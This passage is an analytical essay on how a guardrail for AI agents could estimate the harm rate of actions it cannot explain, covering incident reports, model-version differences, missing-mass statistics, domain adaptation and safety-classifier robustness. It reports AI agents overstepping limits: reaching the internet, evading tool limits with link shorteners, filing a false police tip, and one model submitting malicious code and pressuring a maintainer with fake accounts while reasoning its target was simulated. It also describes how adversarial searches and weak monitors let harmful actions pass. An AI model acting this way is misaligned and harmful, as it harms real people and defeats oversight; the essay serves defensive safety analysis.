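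The guardrail needs the rate of unauthorised transfers among completions that send data somewhere, but these low figures cover all completions, most of which send nothing. Suppose one completion in 10,000 proposes a transfer to an outside machine. Then up to 2% of those transfers could be unauthorised, and with r at 60%, any h above about 1.5% is enough to block the transfer. The monitoring figure is therefore compatible with either allowing or blocking it.

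Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour give much higher rates for the same model. According to the same notes, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of coding tests in which the testers had filled in part of the work beforehand, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. These tests measure behaviour only in bad situations, whereas monitoring also covers a huge number of ordinary ones. The rate among a company's own unexplained cases presumably falls between the test and monitoring rates.

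Another set of figures shows how much the rate depends on the total. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents in which the model reached the open internet, or about one in 47,000 runs. But the review had missed some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January.

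Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to security and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of one in 120 million transcripts. A transcript isn't quite the same unit as a test run, but most of the 2,500-fold drop in the rate comes from adding material in which nobody would expect a break-in.

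All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The rate within those misconfigured tests must be higher than either published fraction, but it is a poor guide to office work because Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

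### Incident reports

Incident databases and company disclosures record harms but not the total number of actions. A recent example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorts cases into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal impact.

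A case gets onto such a list because something went wrong. If the company treats every reported case as harmful, h is 100%, which is no better than assuming the worst. If it divides the number of incidents by a guess at the number of actions, h is only as accurate as the guess. Guessing a billion actions instead of ten million makes h one-hundredth as high.

Incident reports are more useful for estimating how often harmful actions go unexplained, which the company needs to know to test the resemblance premise. It could replay 50 reported incidents through its guardrail and count how many the guardrail fails to explain. If the count is 20, or 40%, that is ten times the 4% assumed earlier for harmless actions, so h is again about 2.9%. Medical researchers use the same logic when they compare patients with a rare disease to healthy people without knowing how common the disease is.

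The method still needs a base rate from another source. It also assumes that reported incidents are typical of harmful actions, but people are more likely to report the strange ones. If half of the unexplained harms get reported but only a tenth of the familiar blunders do, then an unexplained share of 40% among reports corresponds to about 12% among all harms. The ratio falls to 3, and h to about 0.9%. For the data transfer, the total falls from 1.8% to 0.6%.

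### The same context, with a different model

Past actions in the same context are a natural choice, but there are usually few of them. The context of an AI agent's action also includes the model that runs the agent, and companies replace models every few months.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems and discovered that some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts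 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

The rate of unsanctioned action depends on which runs are counted. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across all the models, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs, or 8%, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. For Mythos 5 alone, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives 9 runs out of 43, or 21%. That leaves one run out of 79 for the other models, or 1.3%. A guardrail that used the pooled 8% would greatly underestimate the rate for Mythos 5 and overestimate it for the other models.

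*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found even larger differences. It put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to reach the permitted target and tested whether the model would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The rate was 8% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, and after Mythos 5 it fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Across OpenAI's models it rose, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

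These attack rates come from situations built to tempt a model, so they can't serve as h for office work, but they show how fast a rate can go out of date. If the company's agent had moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and the old log overstated h by the same factor of 200, an estimate of 20% should be 0.1%. An upgrade like the one from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would be worse, because the old log might contain no harms at all.

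Pooling the versions still gives a weak estimate. The average attack rate across the eight models is about 13.5%, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With a spread that wide, the usual pooling model gives the average only as much weight as about one and a half observations of the new model, so a handful of actual observations would outweigh it.

The newer models' low rates may not carry over to real work either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they would act as intended), so the researchers can't say how much of the drop is real improvement. Practical obstacles were the main reason GPT-5.5 gave in its reasoning for not completing an attack, so its rate might not stay at zero with an easier target. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is also hard to interpret, because the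 model stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were made up.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the company's experience with earlier models to argue that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Kinds of action seen once

Among the candidate classes, first occurrences have the best mathematical support. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a method for estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case will be of a kind that has never appeared before.

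Let pₓ be the probability that an action is of kind x, and suppose that the actions are independent draws from a fixed source. Kind x fails to appear in n actions with probability (1 − pₓ)ⁿ. Adding up over all kinds gives the expected missing mass:

expected missing mass after n actions = Σ pₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ

Nobody knows the pₓ, and most of the kinds in the sum have never appeared. But now consider f₁, the number of kinds that appear exactly once, which statisticians call singletons. Kind x appears exactly once with probability n pₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹, so

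expected f₁ / n = Σ pₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the expected missing mass after n − 1 actions. In a long log, one action makes practically no difference, so f₁/n estimates the missing mass. More intuitively, if we remove one action from the log at random, the remaining log has no other action of its kind exactly when the removed action was a singleton, which happens with probability f₁/n. The company's log has 100 singletons in 10,000 actions, so the chance that the next action is of a new kind is about 1%.

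The same derivation works for harm. Give each kind its own harm probability hₓ, and let g₁ be the number of singletons that did harm. Then

expected g₁ / n = Σ pₓ hₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the probability that the next action is of an unseen kind and does harm. In the log, g₁ is 20, which gives 0.2%. The whole log has a harm rate of 0.3%, so about two-thirds of the expected harm from the next action comes from kinds not in the log. Dividing 0.2% by the missing mass of 1% gives a harm rate of 20% for new kinds. The singletons' average is therefore a reasonable estimate of h for an action that really is the first of its kind, as long as the source stays the same.

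First occurrences include more than the singletons, because each of the ten common kinds also had a first occurrence early in the log. If none of those ten actions did harm, the rate among all first occurrences is 20 in 110, or about 18%. Good's method leaves those ten out because they were new only in the sense that the log had hardly begun, when even ordinary actions are the first of their kind.

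Sometimes the wider count is better, though. Suppose that in another company 400 new kinds of action come up, 20 of them do harm, and the company bans those 20. If 300 of the harmless kinds come up again, they stop being singletons, while the banned ones stay singletons forever. The log then shows 20 harms among 100 singletons, although only 5% of first occurrences did harm. A ban breaks the assumption of a fixed source, and it pushes the singleton rate up. (An agent that chooses its actions with the guardrail in mind breaks the assumption in a more worrying way.)

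The estimate is also imprecise when there are few singletons. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model is asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers fall into six groups, three of which contain a single answer, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. This is close to the true figure of 21%, but one singleton fewer would have made the estimate 13%, and one more 27%. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50% when it depends heavily on singletons, though here it only moves from 20% to 20.4%. For the company's log, a 95% interval around the 20 harmful singletons runs from about 12 to 31, so the harm from unseen kinds could be anywhere from 0.12% to 0.31%.

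### How finely to describe an action

The 20% harm rate among singletons depends on what the company counts as a kind of action, and it appears only at an intermediate level of description. If the company describes each action so exactly, down to the file name and the minute, that no two are alike, all 10,000 are singletons. The estimated missing mass is then 100%, and the harm rate among singletons is 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%, which is the average over all actions. If the company instead sorts the 100 rare actions into ten families of ten, the log has no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero and there is no singleton rate to use.

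Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured how much the description matters. They define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the data, where τ is the number of examples a system needs to be reliable. With τ set to 1, this is the missing mass. They applied the measure to data from wrist and body sensors used to recognise what a wearer is doing. The recordings, from two people, were divided into 1,533 five-second windows and covered 14 activities. Distinguishing the tilt of the sensor as well gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass of the same data rose with each refinement.

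With a still finer description of a second data set of 1,674 windows, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they take the match as evidence that the problem is general. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could have changed the sensor figure by choosing finer or coarser steps of tilt. The samples are also small, and in the recordings of two people, neighbouring windows overlap by half, so they aren't independent draws.

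Their calculations also use observed frequencies as probabilities, so a state that never appeared gets a probability of zero. With τ at 1, the blind-spot mass would therefore always be zero, even though Good's estimate is meant to measure the probability of unseen states. With τ at 5, Good's method would add the share of the data in states seen exactly five times. The reported percentages are therefore, if anything, a little low for the descriptions they chose.

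Pal and colleagues split a system's accuracy into accuracy on well-supported states and accuracy in the blind spot, each weighted by the probability of that kind of state. This has the same form as the guardrail's formula and the same gap, because nobody has measured the accuracy in the blind spot. They also define a risk-weighted version in which falls count for more than walking, but they chose the weights in their example for illustration. The count of harmful singletons takes its weights from actual outcomes, which is an advantage if the company can trace them.

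A case in Anthropic's October report shows how much the choice of past cases depends on how the action is described. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page it found a police form for tips about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. Described as a form submission, this is a familiar kind of action that usually does no harm, but described as a witness statement to the police, it may well have been the first of its kind. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts or make purchases, but did not rule out submitting forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

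### A new kind of action and a missing explanation

Missing mass describes the log, while the residual weight r describes the explanations of one action, so an action can be new without being puzzling. The first time the company's agent orders printer toner, the log contains nothing like it, but the guardrail can explain the order, and r is low. The guardrail's list can also omit the true explanation of a familiar action. The agent may have deleted old backups hundreds of times, but the list may not include the fact that the nightly copying job has been failing since March, which changes what the next deletion will do.

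This limits how we can use the 20%, which is an estimate for new kinds of action, while h concerns missing explanations. Harm doesn't depend only on the kind of action. A deletion whose true explanation is missing may be much more dangerous than the average deletion, and counting singletons wouldn't reveal that. If harm did depend only on the kind, we could estimate h from the share of unexplained actions that are the first of their kind, using 20% for those and the common kinds' rate of about 0.1% for the rest. With r at 60%, the guardrail would then block once more than about 7% of unexplained actions were the first of their kind, which doesn't seem unlikely.

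The guardrail could apply Good's method directly to explanations. It could sample 15 explanations of the data transfer, group them by meaning, and count the groups that came up once. With three such groups, it would estimate a 20% chance that the next sample is an explanation it hasn't produced yet. This estimate covers only explanations that the sampler is able to produce. If the sampler's theories are all about files and users, it can't produce the court order, so that explanation doesn't affect the count.

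Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, deal with a similar gap for language models that answer questions. Their method returns a set of sampled answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Since the right answer may not be among the samples, they allow the set to include an extra member called "Everything Else", and use Good's estimate to decide when to include it. The guarantee concerns the distribution of correct answers, which they keep separate from the distribution the model samples from. A guardrail with a record of correct explanations could perhaps use a similar method to check whether its list is long enough. But "Everything Else", like Savage's "something else", doesn't indicate how often the unlisted answers are dangerous.

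### Past surprises whose outcome came to light

The closest reference class is earlier cases in which the guardrail's explanations failed and somebody later found out what had happened. Using it means reasoning from past ignorance to present ignorance. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend a version of that step in *Inductive Reasoning about Unawareness* (2013). In the standard logical models of belief and awareness, a person can't believe that there are propositions she is unaware of. Grant and Quiggin argue that she can still find inductive support for the idea that such propositions exist, because she remembers learning of possibilities that had never occurred to her and can see that other people are unaware of things she knows.

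A guardrail's operators have both kinds of evidence, since they can look up past cases in which the true explanation was missing from the list and compare the list with those of other guardrails. As with Stanford's induction about scientists, this evidence supports a residual weight above zero. It helps them estimate h only if they also recorded whether each case did harm. If four of 50 known cases did, h is 8%. The backup deletion then comes to 0.51% and goes ahead, while the data transfer comes to 4.9% and does not.

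Those 50 cases may overstate the rate of harm because of how they came to light. Suppose there were 1,000 unexplained cases, of which 10 did harm. People complain about harm, so investigators looked into all 10 of those, but into only 90 of the other 990. Their files would show harm in 10 of 100 cases, or 10%, when the true rate is 1%. For the data transfer, using 10% gives a total of 6.1%, while using 1% gives 0.7%.

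Harms that surface late have the opposite effect, making the estimated harm rate too low. Claude submitted the false murder tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, according to TechCrunch (as relayed by Bot Mutiny), and in early October told the police, who had already marked the tip as spam. The January break-in that the first scan missed took about seven months to find. Anyone who had calculated a harm rate in the meantime would have counted both as harmless. If the company knows of two harms in 200 unexplained cases, h appears to be 1% and the guardrail allows the data transfer. If two more harms among those cases have yet to be discovered, h is actually 2%, the total is 1.3%, and the guardrail should have blocked the transfer.

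Leaving out recent cases allows time for harm to show, but with a seven-month delay, many of the remaining cases would come from models the company no longer uses. Those cases may be a poor guide to the current model, since tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 gave rates that differ by a factor of 200. A shorter delay keeps the record relevant but misses more of the harms. No length of delay avoids both errors, and the right compromise depends on how often the company changes its model.

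Some cases never enter this class, because a wrong explanation fitted them. While planning its attack, Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was a simulated character. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human maintainer who uses such an assistant would have that file too. They listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it. A guardrail that accepted "the target is simulated" as a represented hypothesis could treat such an attack as well explained and give it a low r. To find these failures, the company would also have to investigate a random sample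 of the actions that its guardrail classed as explained.

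## Why novel requests may not resemble past ones

Past cases are a guide to the next request only if that request comes from the same source, however carefully the company investigates them. A novel request is unlike the data the guardrail learned from (machine-learning researchers call it out-of-distribution). Past data may be a good guide to a novel request or no guide at all, depending on what is new about it.

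### New proportions, new consequences and new requests

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, describe a spam filter trained on one person's work email. It may do badly on the same person's private email because those messages have different content, attachments and senders. This is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the rule linking each input to its label, here the definition of spam, stays the same.

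Past data can often repair this. Suppose the company has traced 1,000 past unexplained cases. Of these, 900 concerned files, and 9 of them did harm (1%). The other 100 sent something to an outside machine, and 10 of them did harm (10%). The average harm rate is 1.9%. Next quarter the agent takes on more correspondence, and half of its unexplained requests are transfers. The company can reweight each past case by the new share of its type divided by the old share, which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for files and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for transfers:

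(9 × 0.56 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 ≈ 5.5%

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this as the classical solution. It is right on average with enough data, but it can be very imprecise. Here, ten harmful transfers account for about nine-tenths of the estimate. If the company had happened to find six instead, the estimate would be 3.5%.

Reweighting also requires the link between request and harm to stay the same. Suppose the mix of requests doesn't change but the nightly copying job fails, so deleted files have no backup. Every weight is 1, and the estimated average stays at 1.9%. But if the failure raises the harm rate for file cases from 1% to 20%, the true average is 19%. The requests look the same as before, so the change can be detected only from their outcomes.

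Some requests have no past counterpart. Suppose the company gives the agent a payment card, and next quarter a tenth of its unexplained requests are payments. The weight for payments would be their future share divided by their past share, which is 0.1 divided by zero. Adding more cases involving files to the log wouldn't help, because it would still contain no past payments to reweight.

| What is new | Example | Estimate from past cases | True average |
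|---|---|---|---|
| The proportions | Half of the requests are now transfers | 5.5% after reweighting | 5.5% |
| The link to harm | The nightly copying has failed | 1.9% | 19% |
| The request itself | A tenth of the requests are payments | 1.9%, with payments left out | Between 1.7% and 11.7% |

The log contains no payments, so if the company gives them the 10% harm rate of data transfers, it assumes that the two resemble each other. Describing both as "sending something outside" would make the log cover payments, but it relies on the same assumption. Some machine-learning methods do something similar by training a network to find features that help with the task but don't reveal which data set an example came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that an example's origin may itself carry information about its label. It adds that making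 two sets of inputs look alike can't create labels where the original data had none.

### What a learner can't guarantee

Learning from one source of data to make predictions about another is called domain adaptation, and researchers have worked out some of its limits. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that has past examples with labels and new examples without them. A guardrail is in this position when it has a log with outcomes and a queue of new requests. They examine three assumptions:

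- Covariate shift: the same input has the same probability of each label in both sources.
- Similar inputs: no region where two of the learner's rules could disagree is much more common in one source than in the other.
- A shared rule: at least one rule available to the learner makes few errors on both sources.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared rule are together enough for a learner to do well on new examples. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift can't replace either one. If covariate shift holds with only one of the other two conditions, then for any learning method and any amount of data, the new examples can be labelled so that, with probability at least one half, the learner's error rate on them is at least 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

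One of their examples, adapted here to use requests instead of abstract points, shows how this happens. Suppose every request has a score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail allows requests below a cutoff and blocks the rest. Past requests were spread evenly across the range. Those scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 did harm, and all others were harmless. The best cutoff is 0.85, which wrongly blocks only the 5% of requests scoring above 0.95.

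Now every new request scores above 0.95, so the old cutoff blocks them all. A guardrail that reweights its log towards the new requests uses only past cases above 0.95, which show no harm, so it allows them all. Reweighting gets every request right if the new requests are harmless and every one wrong if they are harmful, while the old cutoff does the opposite. The company can't tell which method to use because the log and the new requests look the same in both situations.

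In the harmful version, the same score means something different for new requests than for past ones, which violates covariate shift. The proof avoids this by placing past and new requests on alternate points of a very fine grid, so that no exact request occurs in both groups. The assumption that identical requests are equally harmful then holds however harmful the new ones turn out to be. This lack of overlap is also plausible in practice. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if the range of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both, and people seldom word a long request identically twice.

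These are worst-case results. Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines, so real tasks must be related in ways that the three assumptions don't capture. But Ben-David and Urner (2012) show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of that data can be unlabelled, though, which makes it much easier to obtain.

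The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation also stop applying if the company traces the outcomes of its first few hundred payments, because this gives it labels from the new source. Redko and colleagues list seven papers on the hardness of domain adaptation, and all the impossibility results among them concern learners with no such labels. The two papers that allow these labels are about how many the learner needs.

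### Detecting novelty instead

The guardrail may not need a harm rate for novel requests if it can recognise and refuse them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, analyse a detector that trains only on familiar inputs and must then sort a mixture of familiar and new ones. They call the task learnable if, in every situation considered, the detector's error approaches that of the best available rule as the training data grow.

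A detector can't learn to tell new inputs from familiar ones if the situations it must handle include some where the two overlap. Such overlap is realistic, since a hijacked agent may ask for a file in the same words as an honest one. Even without overlap, a detector built from a standard fully connected neural network can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Requests of limited length meet that condition, but there are so many possible requests that the result offers little reassurance.

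Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection works, for instance with images whose content and style differ clearly from the familiar ones. They advise designing different detectors for different settings rather than expecting a universal one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, under which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, and several of the negative results become positive. A company relying on this standard might not know whether its own log was long enough.

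Even a perfect detector wouldn't give us h. Novelty raises the odds of harm only if harmful requests are novel more often than harmless ones, and most novel requests in a growing company presumably come from new projects. If 2% of 1,000 novel requests would do harm, refusing them all would prevent 20 harms and block 980 legitimate requests. That may be justified for an agent that controls a power station, but it would make an office assistant nearly useless.

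### Why unexplained cases keep changing

Unlike other reference classes, the class of unexplained cases changes as its members are investigated. A case is unexplained when it fits no known pattern, and each investigation adds to the known patterns. Suppose the company traces 200 such cases and finds two harms, a rate of 1%. Five recurring problems caused 150 of the cases, so the company adds those five to the guardrail's hypotheses. The other 50 cases each had a different cause.

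From then on, the guardrail can explain the recurring problems, and only requests like the other 50 remain unexplained. If both harms were among those 50, the harm rate for unexplained requests is 4%. For the data transfer, with r at 60%, the total is 0.68% if h is the old average of 1%, and 2.48% if h is 4%. The guardrail therefore allows the transfer when it uses the old average, although it should block it. If both harms came from the recurring problems, the old average is probably too high. Either way, as the company learns to explain more of its past cases, those cases become less similar to the ones it still can't explain.

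Harm rates can also shift within months as the model is updated and the agent is given new tools and uses. If an agent without a payment card proposes to pay a fraudulent invoice, nothing happens and the log records a harmless action. Once the agent has a card, the same proposal costs money. If a department starts using the agent for legal correspondence, its requests may look like requests for any other letter but have far more serious consequences if they go wrong.

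A single missing explanation can also affect many requests at once. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 deletions that the guardrail can't explain, each with a 0.3% chance of harm. If the chances are independent, we should expect about three harmful deletions, with a 95% chance of at least one. But suppose instead that there is a 0.3% chance that the copying job has failed, and that all 1,000 deletions are harmful if it has and harmless if it hasn't. The expected number is still three, and h is still 0.3% for each deletion. The company will almost certainly see no harm, but there is a 0.3% chance that it will lose everything in those folders.

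Shared causes also make a long log less informative than it looks. Suppose 10,000 actions over 20 months did no harm. The rule of three, which treats the actions as independent, gives an upper limit of about 0.03% on the harm rate. But if a hidden fault tends to be present or absent for a whole month, the log contains only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit on the chance of a bad month is 3/20, or 15%. Logging more actions each month wouldn't lower that limit.

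### Searching for an action that passes

An average harm rate describes actions that arrive without regard to the guardrail. An agent or a user may instead keep trying until something harmful gets through. Suppose that 0.3% of unexplained actions are harmful and that the guardrail uses exactly this figure for h. Its estimate for any one of them is then at most 0.3%, below the threshold of 1%, so it allows them all. The chance that 500 independent tries include at least one harmful action is

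1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

If each action independently has a 0.3% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 26% after 100 tries and 95% after 1,000, even though the guardrail's 0.3% estimate is correct for every action.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If all 500 are small variations on one request, they probably succeed or fail together, and the chance stays closer to 0.3%. But a search can also favour harmful actions. If it raises their share to 3%, 100 tries give a 95% chance of finding one. An average from ordinary use can't account for this, since nobody was searching when the company compiled it.

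In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a large effect. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the outputs, either by setting a fixed limit for each or by keeping a running total. But if the company accepts a 1% chance of harm over 500 actions, each action can carry a risk of only about 0.002%. The ordinary backup deletion carries a risk of about 0.2%, a hundred times that limit. To keep the agent useful, the company would have to accept a larger total risk, allow fewer risky actions or find much better evidence that most of them are safe.

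### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar material

Most guardrails in use today are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe without weighing explanations, and their accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrails on 1,300 published prompts and 145 written for the study. The guardrail that did best on the published prompts classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. The new set is small, but its size alone doesn't explain a gap of 57 points. Part of the gap may exist because the new prompts were harder, not just unfamiliar.

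A similar drop appears in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), which describes a competition entry. One trained classifier scored 0.834 in validation, on data like its training data, and 0.448 on test data from a different distribution. The paper calls this the "validation illusion". Choosing the classifier with the best validation score favours features that stop working once the data change, so a good score can be a misleading guide to performance on new data.

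In some tests, new categories of harm cause less trouble than new styles. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four risk topics from its classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on them. On three of the four, it did about as well as a version trained on all the data. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2%. Perhaps copyright violations have less in common with other unsafe requests, which often explicitly involve violence, abuse or crime. The average result on the other three topics would not have predicted the drop.

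Guardrails also do poorly with specialised rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests them against the safety policies of particular fields. On UNESCO's policies for education, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught an average of 23% of unsafe cases across four risk categories, ranging from 12% to 53%. It made no false alarms, so a company that watched only for complaints about wrongly blocked requests would have seen no sign of a problem.

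A guardrail that compares a probability with a threshold depends as much on accurate probabilities as on correct labels. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on formats and policies absent from the classifiers' training data, such as unfamiliar logs of an agent's actions and rules stated only at test time. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. Every public guardrail they tested had a gap of more than 30 percentage points on at least one of three benchmarks. A guardrail can therefore be confident and wrong about a novel request, so the request may never look unexplained.

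Pham and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They rewrote each of 1,000 published safety cases as a prompt, a reply, a conversation, a log of one agent and a log of several agents, then trained a small classifier to judge all versions of a case the same way. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose by 45 points on average. Its calibration error fell by 35 points. Varied training can evidently carry over to formats the classifier hasn't seen, at least if the underlying harm is the same.

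In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity to judge whether a request is harmful. They used reworded harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones rewritten to sound alarming. Across 15 models, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model itself refused. The best type of monitor caught 44% of the harmful requests, while the model's own refusals caught 32%.

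That gain is less useful than it seems, because it followed the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from replies that hedged or declined in words the refusal count had missed. Readings that were more independent of that decision did worse on reworded requests. In every model, the original version of one such monitor ranked requests less accurately than a simple classifier based on word frequencies. A company that added one of these monitors to a model might mistake it for an independent check, when it would mostly repeat the model's own decision.

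Classifiers also mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares how models handle harmless requests from a fixed set and from a newly generated one. Claude 3.5, an older model, wrongly refused about 32% in both sets, but when the requests changed, GPT-4o dropped from third to ninth in the rankings and Grok 4 rose from sixth to third. The paper's explanation is that harmless requests near a sensitive subject share many surface features with harmful ones. A test by Schwarz, cited by Mishra and colleagues, fits this explanation. When a harmful and a harmless request were on the same topic, the monitors tested ranked the harmful one higher only 59% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

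These failures matter for h if the company uses a classifier to count the harms in its log. Suppose that 3% of novel requests are harmful but the classifier recognises only a third of them. The measured harm rate is then 1%, so the guardrail allows the data transfer, although the total at the true rate is 1.88%. False alarms raise the measured rate. If the classifier also flags 10% of the harmless requests, the measured rate is more than 10%, and nearly all of the flagged requests are harmless.

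The most encouraging result comes from moving a classifier between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) kept a harm classifier fixed and tested it on prompts from new sources. On one multilingual set, the best classifier had a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, which is the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts. On another set, covering formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, the classifiers missed only about 5% of the harmful prompts. A request in Javanese may look entirely new to a system that learned mostly from other languages, even though it asks for something familiar.

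### Familiar causes behind new requests

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a general requirement that every future event share its causal mechanism with some past event. A mechanism is a function that determines an outcome from its causes and some random noise. Past data therefore already bear on the mechanisms that will govern future events, just as the same laws of physics apply to every new machine. The mechanisms stay fixed, although a predictor's estimate of which ones are correct may change as evidence comes in.

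The strongest reply to the worry about novel requests is that a new type of request can go wrong in the same way as past ones. Suppose the agent is about to make its first payment. Its log contains no payments but many emails, 0.5% of which went to the wrong recipient because the agent picked the wrong entry from a list. If the agent picks payees in the same way, and the bank fails to recover 60% of misdirected payments, the guardrail can estimate the chance of losing money through this mechanism as 0.5% × 60% = 0.3%.

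The same reasoning helps when the link between a request and harm seems to change. Deleting the only copy of a file would have destroyed it before the copying job failed as well as after. The failure changed only whether another copy existed. A guardrail can check for another copy if it represents this condition, but not if it uses only the average harm rate of deletions. Ben-David and colleagues ended their paper by calling for new assumptions about how two data sources are related that experts could judge for a real task, and the assumption that the sources share mechanisms is a good candidate.

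The design also includes a way to look for them. Bengio and colleagues describe a neural network's direct answers as fast but potentially brittle on unfamiliar inputs, so they add an Explainer, a model that proposes statements relevant to a question, such as "the payee is on the approved list". The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over them to reach its answer.

But the reply does more to lower r than to estimate h. If the guardrail has recognised the mechanism behind a payment, that mechanism belongs to a represented hypothesis and no longer to the catch-all. The requirement is only that some past event had the same mechanism, and nobody may have noticed that event. A more modest argument for h is that unidentified mechanisms were presumably at work in the past too, so the record includes the harm they did. That supports an average harm rate if they operate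 about as often as before. But a fault that affected one action in 10,000 last year may affect every payment this year, and then the old average is far too low even though no mechanism has changed.

The paper's guarantee of caution is also limited. It concerns cases where the predictor is confident and the ideal Bayesian posterior isn't, such as when the predictor puts the probability of harm below 1% while the posterior puts it above 2%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such queries shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided that the predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it will actually receive. They state that this holds across the distribution of queries, not for each one. After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries, much as a well-established scientific theory can fail when an experiment reaches untested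 conditions.

Rare overconfidence can still matter a great deal. If it affects one query in 10,000, an agent that makes a million queries will encounter it about 100 times. Novel requests are likely to be overrepresented among these cases, and searching for actions that pass would make overconfident estimates even more common. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their guarantees.

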